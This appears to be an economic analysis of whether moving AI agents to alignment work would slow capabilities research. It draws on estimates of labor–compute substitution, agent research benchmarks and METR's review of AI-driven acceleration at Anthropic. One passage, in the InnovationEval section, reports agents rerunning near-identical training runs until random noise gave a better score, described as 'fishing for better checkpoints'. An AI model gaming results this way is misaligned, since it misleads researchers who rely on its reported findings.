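Before this study, people who argued that compute would hold back research had to take their σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of 0.7 from US manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and machines. That value comes from work by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives the range of their 2021 US estimates as 0.5 to 0.7. In the worked example, with a σ of 0.7, moving 20% of labor to alignment work reduces software progress by 6%, and moving half reduces it by 19%. At that value, even unlimited labor could speed up progress only about fivefold.

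The factory estimates rest on much better data than any estimates for AI labs, but it isn't clear why labs should resemble factories. Factories make known products with known methods, while researchers choose what to test and can look for ways to test it with less compute. This is one reason Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubts that the factory figure applies to AI research. On the other hand, part of the substitution across an industry happens because customers switch to plants that use less labor. A single lab cannot adjust in that way, so the industry figure may overstate how easily a lab can substitute between labor and compute.

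In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied image-recognition and object-detection models published from 2012 to 2021. They measured how much each model improved on the baseline of its time, then related that improvement to the compute used for the model and to the research team's human capital, which they inferred from the members' publication records. In the pooled results, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress.

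The estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, clustered tightly around 1. Under these estimates, there would be no surplus labor at any scale, but moving a fifth of labor to alignment work would reduce research output by only about 6%.

I would not put much weight on that 6%, and the unit of labor is the main reason.

Human capital in the study is an index with no natural scale, so 1% more of it is not the same as 1% more staff. The compute figure covers training the published model but not the experiments that led to it. The test of σ uses an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, so it is poorly suited to detecting strong complementarity. The study also covers a period when large experiments were much less of an obstacle, since researchers in 2015 could often test an idea at full scale on a few chips.

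### What spending shares can reveal

Spending figures offer a more direct way to estimate labor's output elasticity. The elasticity equals labor's share of the budget if the lab's last dollar adds as much output whether it buys staff or compute, and if doubling every input would double output. For example, if labor is 40% of the budget, hiring 1% more staff costs 0.4% of the budget and should raise research output by about 0.4%.

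The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. On those figures, labor's share of the total would be 41%, which implies that losing a fifth of labor would slow progress by about 9%. Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI spread the $1 billion over several years in its accounts, that outsiders don't know how the company separates research compute from its $3 billion of training compute, and that the figures include projections for the last quarter. It therefore combines the two categories into about $5 billion of research and development compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The salary figure may also leave out stock and other pay. Whitfill and Wu assumed in their own wage data that salary makes up 40% of total compensation, and at that rate OpenAI's staff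 would have cost $1.75 billion.

| Cost of staff | Compute counted | Labor's share | Progress lost if 20% of labor moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 41% | 9% |
| $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 13% | 3% |
| $1.75 billion | $1 billion | 64% | 13% |
| $1.75 billion | $4.5 billion | 28% | 6% |

The accounting alone can therefore change the estimated loss by a factor of four. Using labor's share from research in general does not help much, because most US research organizations spend far less on computing than an AI lab does. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used payroll data from these organizations to put labor's elasticity at about 0.8, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 on similar grounds.

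Even an accurate spending share would measure what the lab believes about its inputs, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and the lab could be mistaken or unable to act on its beliefs. One commenter on the 2025 study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, and doubling its chips by only 18%. That would make labor's elasticity about 2.5 times that of compute, but in the reported OpenAI figures, salaries were only 0.7 times spending on research compute. If the guess is roughly right, hiring limits probably keep labs from employing as many researchers as they would like, and the spending share understates what labor contributes.

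σ also cannot be estimated from labor's share in a single year. Its value hardly matters for a small change in labor. If labor's share really was 41% in 2024, losing a fifth of labor that year would have reduced research output by 8% to 9%, whether σ was 0.5 or 2.58. But if agents increased labor tenfold while compute stayed the same, losing a fifth would reduce output by about 2% with a σ of 0.5, 9% with a σ of 1, and 15% with a σ of 2.58.

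The 2024 figures are a poor guide to the present. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from roughly $7 billion in 2024, and agents now do much of the work that salaries used to pay for. The relevant share today would include the inference compute that runs those agents, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on it. Such data could be more informative than the salary data was, because a lab can add or remove agents far more quickly than it can hire people.

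Cunningham and colleagues also suggest ways to measure σ directly. A lab could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. But doubling may be too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. In a balanced lab, doubling labor alone would raise progress by 33% with a σ of 0.5 and by 47% with a σ of 2.58, and few managers could guess that precisely. With ten times the labor, progress would be 1.8 times as fast in the first case and 4.6 times as fast in the second. Hiring that many people for an experiment would be extremely expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues note that a lab could use AI labor instead.

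## Whether better agents need less compute

A lab short of experiment compute can buy more chips or use the ones it has more efficiently. The main objection to premise 2 is that using them more efficiently takes labor. If agents reduce the compute needed for each useful result, a lab that moves them to alignment loses their work and also gets fewer useful results from its chips.

In principle σ already covers this effect, because saving compute is one way for labor to replace it. But a σ taken from factories may miss it, and even a small effect can matter. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, a lab with 10 units of labor and 1 of compute lost 2% of its software progress by moving a fifth of its labor. If the lab also got 5% less out of each chip as a result, the loss would be about 7%.

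### Five ways to save compute

Imagine a lab with ten ideas, only one of which works. Each test takes one unit of compute, so testing everything takes ten.

The lab could choose its experiments better. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and reading their results correctly. An agent with enough taste to reject half of the bad ideas while keeping the good one would cut the compute needed to 5.5 units. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a closely related skill. It gave models the descriptions of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same project, and asked them to predict each score. A naive prediction is that each score will equal the previous one. Models have closed about half the gap between that prediction's error and the unavoidable error from random variation.

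A better agent could also stop bad runs early. If failures become obvious a quarter of the way through, stopping the nine bad runs at that point reduces the total to 3.25 units. Agents still do this less than people. In the main TasteVal experiment, the best human attempts proposed about 49 experiments each and canceled 5. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and canceled 1.6, and Claude Fable 5.1 canceled 0.6. Fable tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea midway.

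Testing on smaller models can save far more compute. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so a test with a tenth of the model size and a tenth of the data uses about a hundredth of the compute. This only saves compute if the result carries over to large models, and the main disagreement is about whether it does.

More efficient code and training methods reduce the compute needed for every later experiment, including those run by other researchers. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares how far 18 models can reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had cut this to 3,010 steps and GPT-5.5 to 3,234. Fable 5 eventually reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. According to Prime Intellect, the winning changes were mostly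 to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

Finally, agents can catch bugs before a run starts. A run with a serious bug uses as much compute as a good one, and the lab may learn nothing from it. If a fifth of all runs fail this way, catching every bug would give the lab 25% more useful runs, which is the most that checking can add.

### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

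Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute limits AI research less than estimates from the wider economy suggest. He uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI improving AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. He gives seven reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research, roughly in order of increasing importance.

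Davidson's first three reasons concern the borrowed estimates. First, σ is hard to measure in any industry. Second, most studies look at short periods, and longer-run estimates are higher, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI agents might reorganize a lab's research within days or weeks. Third, the data often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, while AI could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude.

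The fourth is that the estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI progress would be if a lab's researchers were all as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

Next, he argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments, supposedly fixed by the supply of chips, therefore grows as research succeeds.

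The sixth reason is that the borrowed values of σ imply ceilings on how much labor can speed up research that Davidson finds too low. The manufacturing value of 0.7, for example, implies a fivefold ceiling. He considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, partly because he asked AI researchers what they could do with abundant labor. They could, for example, optimize every part of the software or shrink their experiments, and a washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to either.

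Davidson's last reason is that a CES function with σ below 1 treats research as limited by its scarcest input. He thinks there may be several routes to better AI, and a lab needs only one that does not depend on compute-heavy experiments. For example, the lab might extrapolate from small tests or build better software around an existing model.

He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1 (in his notation, ρ between −0.2 and 0). He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, and calls these numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion here as software gains equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, achieved in under a year on existing hardware.

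A σ in that range would weaken the argument about moving agents. In the worked example, moving a fifth of the labor would slow software progress by 8% to 11%, and moving half would slow it by 24% to 29%. A labor surplus could still appear at the bottom of the range, but very late. With a σ of 0.83, the slowdown from moving a fifth of the labor would fall to 2% only after labor had grown 100,000-fold relative to compute.

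However, some of Davidson's reasons have little to do with the number of copies. A lab that moves copies to alignment still runs the same model at the same speed on the remaining work, and it keeps every efficient algorithm it has already found. Davidson expects the gains from "more, smarter, faster workers" to run into bottlenecks less than the gains from more workers alone. So 8% to 11% is probably too high for copies, although his points about reorganizing research and finding other routes also apply to them.

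### Epoch AI's case for one

Davidson was partly answering an Epoch AI post that Forethought quotes. Epoch argued that if labor and experiments are complements, better software can speed up research only until compute becomes the bottleneck. How soon depends on σ, and Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research. But complementarity is common in the rest of the economy, so Epoch thought it should inform expectations about AI too. Using the manufacturing value of 0.7, it expected the acceleration to die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not work out where that limit came from.

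Another argument is that the benefit of some ideas shows up only in models close to frontier size, as it did with multi-query attention. Research taste is of limited help with these ideas. A good researcher might have guessed in 2019 that memory would become a problem, but confirming how much multi-query attention helped still took a large model, and large tests are the hardest to fit into a lab's compute budget.

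Davidson has two answers. First, labs may learn to extrapolate from tests that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. Second, over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

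The historical answer is less convincing because estimates of software progress are so uncertain that a substantial slowdown could have gone unnoticed. It still counts against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter, since progress should then have fallen roughly in line with their number. The history fits better with a milder view, that small tests are enough for most ideas and the rest have to wait for a place in a large test.

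On the milder view, good judgment becomes more valuable as large tests become scarcer. A lab with fifty candidate ideas and enough compute for five large tests a month gains a lot by choosing the best five. It gains much less from having five hundred candidates, unless it can tell which are best.

### What agents have done with limited budgets

The best direct measurement of how much compute a better researcher saves comes from Jaffe and Sherburn. Each of their eight tasks is an open-ended research problem, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second, fixed AI writes and runs the code so that coding skill doesn't affect the result. Every attempt gets one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of use. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best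 attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert did in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Among frontier models, efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

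The final scores improved much less. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above a deliberately weak baseline than the best experts did, and this measure has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. When scores rise slowly toward the end of a run, a slightly higher score can take many more hours of compute to reach. A better agent would therefore save a lot of compute for a lab trying to reach a known target, but a lab that intended to use its whole compute budget might not score much higher.

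A lab might also see less than the full 2.3. The chip runs one experiment at a time, so the result means less than half the time on the same hardware, not less than half the chips. The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test by the startup Synthetic Sciences in which agents had to devise their own measures of progress. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems.

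TasteVal is also small in scale. OpenRSI, a group building tests of AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run, at least 145 times the TasteVal budget.

Agents look much worse when the task requires a new method. In Owen and Bye's InnovationEval test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to match a recent paper's technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol did best, achieving 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

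Both models also wasted compute. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as fishing for better checkpoints. TasteVal found a milder version of the same weakness. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

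GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in training and got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but it still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found that its agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects but made little progress on the research questions.

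The headline results of TasteVal and InnovationEval conflict less than they seem to. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' official submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe, and 8% modified a known method. So agents can save a lot of compute when a good solution can be assembled from known parts, but little or none when someone has to invent one. How much they save inside a lab depends on how much of its software progress comes from assembling known parts.

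An agent that uses compute better may also give a lab more reason to want compute. In Induction Labs' FrontierML, an unrelated benchmark with the same name as Synthetic Sciences', agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training compute and data for each of 21 tasks. These are the average gains that Clark reports in *Import AI 481* (2026):

| Researcher | Points gained with $10 | Points gained with $200 | Difference |
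|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 56.0 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5 did far better with $10 than Kimi did with $200, so a better agent can make up for a much smaller budget. But Opus also gained over three times as much as Kimi from the extra $190. Better agents and bigger budgets can therefore make each other more valuable, even though a better agent needs less compute to reach any particular result.

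### Better agents or more copies

None of these benchmarks tested whether the ten-thousandth copy of an agent is useful. TasteVal compares one researcher with another on one chip, so the factor of 2.3 measures the value of replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5. It doesn't measure what a lab would lose by running fewer copies of Opus 5.5.

For human researchers, taste and headcount are hard to separate, because a lab that moves its best scientist to another project loses that scientist's judgment on the first one. But a lab running ten thousand copies of an AI agent could move nine thousand of them to alignment and still use the same model to choose every capabilities experiment. It would lose the capabilities work those nine thousand copies did, which may or may not have saved compute.

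Some of that work has a limit. Stopping bad runs and checking code before a run take a certain amount of attention per run, so if compute limits the lab to a thousand runs a day, it also limits how many agents can usefully watch them. Choosing experiments has no such limit, since an agent can always think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with compute, for 53% more total cost, though the uncertainty range included no gain. At the recent rate of improvement, waiting about six weeks for a better model would give the same benefit.

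Better research taste could also make copies of agents more valuable again by making compute less scarce. Suppose efficiency kept doubling every three months and each doubling counted as twice the compute. A lab with ten times too much labor for its chips would be back in balance after about ten months, even if it bought no more chips. Moving a fifth of its labor to alignment work would then slow software progress by 11% instead of 2%. The lab would not return to balance if the number of agents grew just as fast, and the calculation assumes that results from single-chip tasks carry over to a whole lab.

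### Using many copies to find the best idea

The most obvious way to get better experiments from many copies of an agent is to have thousands of them write proposals, then run only the best proposal. The benefit depends on how well the lab can recognize it. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

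This rough illustration assumes that proposal quality follows a bell curve. It compares a judge who picks the better of two random proposals 77% of the time with one who does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected quality of each judge's favorite, in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| Proposals written | Judge right 60% of the time | Judge right 77% of the time | Perfect judge |
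|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The better judge does about as well with 10 proposals as the weaker one does with 10,000. If 10,000 copies write one proposal each, moving a fifth of them to alignment work lowers the expected quality of the judge's favorite proposal by less than 2%, and moving half lowers it by less than 5%. Using more copies as judges would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

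A real judge's accuracy is uncertain, because TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether a proposal worked. But the assumption that the value of ideas follows a bell curve matters more. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, each extra proposal is worth more than a bell curve implies, because it might be one of those few. For example, if the value of the best idea grew with the square root of the number of proposals, losing a fifth of the proposals would reduce that value by 11%, provided the lab could identify the best idea.

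So far, writing more proposals has not been enough. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions of human research but matched its concrete approaches much less closely. This is a test of resemblance, so it could miss a good idea that no human had. But Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, observe that language models often produce ideas that look plausible but don't work.

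Si and colleagues built a system that implements the ideas and tests them in parallel on many chips. This avoids the problem of judgment, but it uses more compute, the input that is supposed to be scarce. Running several complete TasteVal attempts and keeping the best also uses more compute: three attempts can use up to 120 hours of chip time instead of 40. A lab can't overcome a shortage of compute by running more copies of an agent if those copies need their own experiments to be useful.

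Large numbers of agent copies could probably save the most compute by writing faster code. An agent can often check in seconds, on a single chip, whether a rewritten routine gives the same output and runs faster. The lab can then try thousands of versions and reliably keep the best, without needing much research taste or experiment compute. A lab that wanted to protect its capabilities progress would keep enough agents on this work until the gains ran out, and move to alignment work the agents writing proposals it lacked the compute to test.

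A lab that moves agents to alignment work would also have to be careful about which people it moves. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents produced in August 2026, so people were presumably still choosing most of the problems. TasteVal does not measure skill at choosing problems. A lab can copy its agents, along with whatever taste they have, but it can't copy the few researchers who are best at choosing problems, so moving them would take them away from their current work.

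## What happened when research labor surged inside labs

In 2025 and 2026, AI greatly increased the research labor available inside frontier labs, so the period is a natural test of premise 2. Capabilities progress should have sped up a lot if labor was still scarce, but only a little if experiment compute was already the scarcer input. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, where progress seems to have sped up a lot. Whether labor alone was responsible depends on how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew over the same period.

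### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

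The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

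The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

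METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring also adds research labor, so acceleration caused by hiring would not show that compute was the constraint. But new researchers bring judgment that extra agents may lack.

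METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so software progress is the likely source. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would both help test premise 2.

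Anthropic's estimates have risen too. As Kwa notes, the company wrote in April that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, it still put the speed-up below 2 in its public risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Greenblatt, whose production function is used throughout the worked examples, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

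### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from METR's finding to estimate how much extra labor it would take to double capabilities progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation starts with software. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so software progress had to more than double for capabilities progress to double. If software originally supplied a share s of capabilities progress, it had to speed up by a factor of

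1 + 1/s

This is 2.5 if s is two thirds and 3 if s is one half. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

She estimates labor from software progress using a Cobb–Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute are about equally important, so software progress grows with the square root of labor. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor gives a slightly lower range, about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

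The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so after some months it needs more labor to maintain the new pace. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes 6.25 times the labor. If each improvement later needs 30% more research input than normal growth in staff and chips can supply, labor must rise by another factor of 1.3², or 1.69, for a total of about 10.6 times the original amount. Cotra's own estimate is roughly 10, and she says substantially more or less is plausible.

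This tenfold increase is a serial labor acceleration, measured in working speed rather than headcount. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Other estimates of the increase in labor

Cotra notes that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. However, this figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People can also be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share.

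Kwa instead started from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean that they did 8 times as much research. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, code output rises by a factor M, and AI does not help with anything else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives a serial labor acceleration of

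U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, this is about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between the two from 0.5 to 2. If extra code were of little use without more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding. To merge 8 times as much code, they would then need AI to make them much faster at writing it, about 23 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code were a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same output.

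The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, the acceleration is about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it is now so easy to produce. Kwa settles on about 2.5 but says others at METR disagree with the modeling and the conclusion.

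This is far below 10 or 12, but the estimates cover different periods and tasks. Kwa's applies to the second quarter, when code output was rising quickly. Output had been 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. Kwa's estimate also leaves out AI's help with other tasks. If AI made people even 1.3 times as fast at those, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The true figure for October was therefore probably above 2.5, though the code data don't establish that it was as high as 12.

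OpenAI described a similar change in September 2026. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and many felt that agents were meaningfully accelerating progress. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The number of experiments is also hard to interpret without knowing their size, since a lab can run twice as many by doubling its compute or by halving the size of each one.

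### Whether experiment compute rose too

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend, but Tadepalli argues that it would not have. When researchers have more ideas ready to test, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a lab has a strong incentive to add more. Under Greenblatt's function, if the price of compute stays constant, a lab whose labor becomes K times as productive should also use K times as much experiment compute.

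If both inputs rise 2.5 times, labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, and compute by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or about 1.51, which multiply to 2.5. On this account, doubling capabilities progress takes a serial labor acceleration of 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate, rather than the 5.3 needed under Greenblatt's function when compute stays on its old path.

Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, 55% to labor and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that this splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

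The result depends on the price of compute. A lab can get more compute for experiments only by buying more chips or taking them away from training and customers, so each additional unit may cost more than the last. If that cost rose steeply, a lab would add less compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. If labor and compute are complements, the share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

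Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to shift compute quickly. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. In his model, a lab whose researchers became five times as productive would then have increased experiment compute by a factor of only about 1.6. He finds this implausible because he expects frontier labs to reconsider every month how they divide their compute. Anthropic probably also had the money to add compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

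None of this establishes that experiment compute rose faster than before. Tadepalli infers that it did from what a well-run lab would do. According to Barlark, METR makes only two relevant statements about compute. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves experiment compute as a possible cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months.

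Tadepalli thinks the second statement is true because Anthropic can keep adding experiment compute. If so, compute could still limit research at any given moment. The statement could also be true because agents need so little extra compute that the supply hardly matters. These two explanations have very different implications for moving agents to alignment work, and the redacted details about bottlenecks might distinguish them.

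Remarks from Anthropic staff, which Tadepalli also uses, fit the idea that experiments increased along with labor. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. According to Brinsa, another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. A third described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." If that is typical, Anthropic could move agents that only write code to alignment work without slowing capabilities research much. Agents that supplied good ideas would still be valuable to that research, since the third researcher named ideas as a bottleneck too.

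Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of extra experiment compute because the compute became useful only once AI had sped up the researchers. That would be a reasonable way to assign credit, and it doesn't change how much moving agents to alignment work slows a lab's software progress. With Greenblatt's function, moving a fifth of the labor slows progress by 12%, whether AI is credited with 44% or 80% of the past acceleration.

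### Could labor alone have done it?

In the earlier CES example with σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double software progress. If software originally supplied two thirds of capabilities progress, capabilities progress can become at most about 1.67 times as fast. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is above this limit, but some of its other estimates are not. The table gives the labor needed for each estimate if labor caused the whole speed-up and experiment compute stayed on its old path.

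| Speed-up in capabilities progress | Speed-up in software progress | Labor needed, Greenblatt's function | Labor needed, CES with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 (low end of interval) | 1.75 | 2.8 times | 7 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.35 | 4.7 times | No amount is enough |
| 2.8 (high end of interval) | 3.7 | 11 times | No amount is enough |

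If labor alone did double capabilities progress, the example is too pessimistic about labor. But the error could be in the starting balance between labor and compute instead of in σ. Labor may have been the scarcer input before agents arrived. If 1% more labor raised software progress by 0.7% instead of 0.5%, and σ is still 0.5, software progress could reach at most about 3.3 times its starting rate, and seven times as much labor would be enough to double capabilities progress. Moving a fifth of that labor to alignment work would slow software progress by 6%, which is half the loss under Greenblatt's function but three times the 2% in the original example.

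Premise 2 holds up better under the lower estimates of the speedup. If capabilities progress sped up only 1.5 times, the original CES example fits with seven times the labor, and moving a fifth of that labor would slow software progress by 3%. If it sped up 1.4 times, the slowdown would be 5%. The public data cannot rule out either speedup, but METR, which also saw the redacted evidence, thought a doubling was more likely.

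### If compute rose as well

If experiment compute rose faster than before, capabilities progress could have doubled even with research labor and experiment compute being strong complements. That does not mean Anthropic has surplus labor. The next table assumes that software progress became 2.5 times as fast, enough to double capabilities progress, and varies how far experiment compute rose above its earlier trend.

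| Experiment compute, compared with its old path | Labor needed, Greenblatt's function | Labor needed, CES with σ = 0.5 | Software progress lost if 20% of labor moves, Greenblatt's function | Software progress lost if 20% of labor moves, CES with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No higher | 5.3 times | No amount is enough | 12% | Not applicable |
| 1.4 times | 4.0 times | 11.7 times | 12% | 3% |
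| 2 times | 3.0 times | 3.3 times | 12% | 9% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 12% | 11% |

If Anthropic raised compute fully in step with labor, as Tadepalli thinks a lab should, the two functions give almost the same loss. Labor and compute stay as well balanced as they were before agents arrived, so there is no surplus. A large surplus arises only if labor grew much faster than compute, as in the second row. This could happen if compute became expensive or Anthropic was slow to reallocate it, the same two conditions that would weaken Tadepalli's argument.

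How much Anthropic's progress would slow if it gave up a fifth of its labor depends on which labor estimate is closer. If AI made people about 12 times faster, as the Slack polls suggest, a σ of 0.5 fits a doubling of progress with only 1.4 times as much experiment compute, and giving up that labor would slow progress only a little. If Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is closer, experiment compute must also have risen about 2.5 times, and progress would slow much more. Kwa's method is more careful than an emoji poll, but the estimate covers an earlier period and only AI's help with coding.

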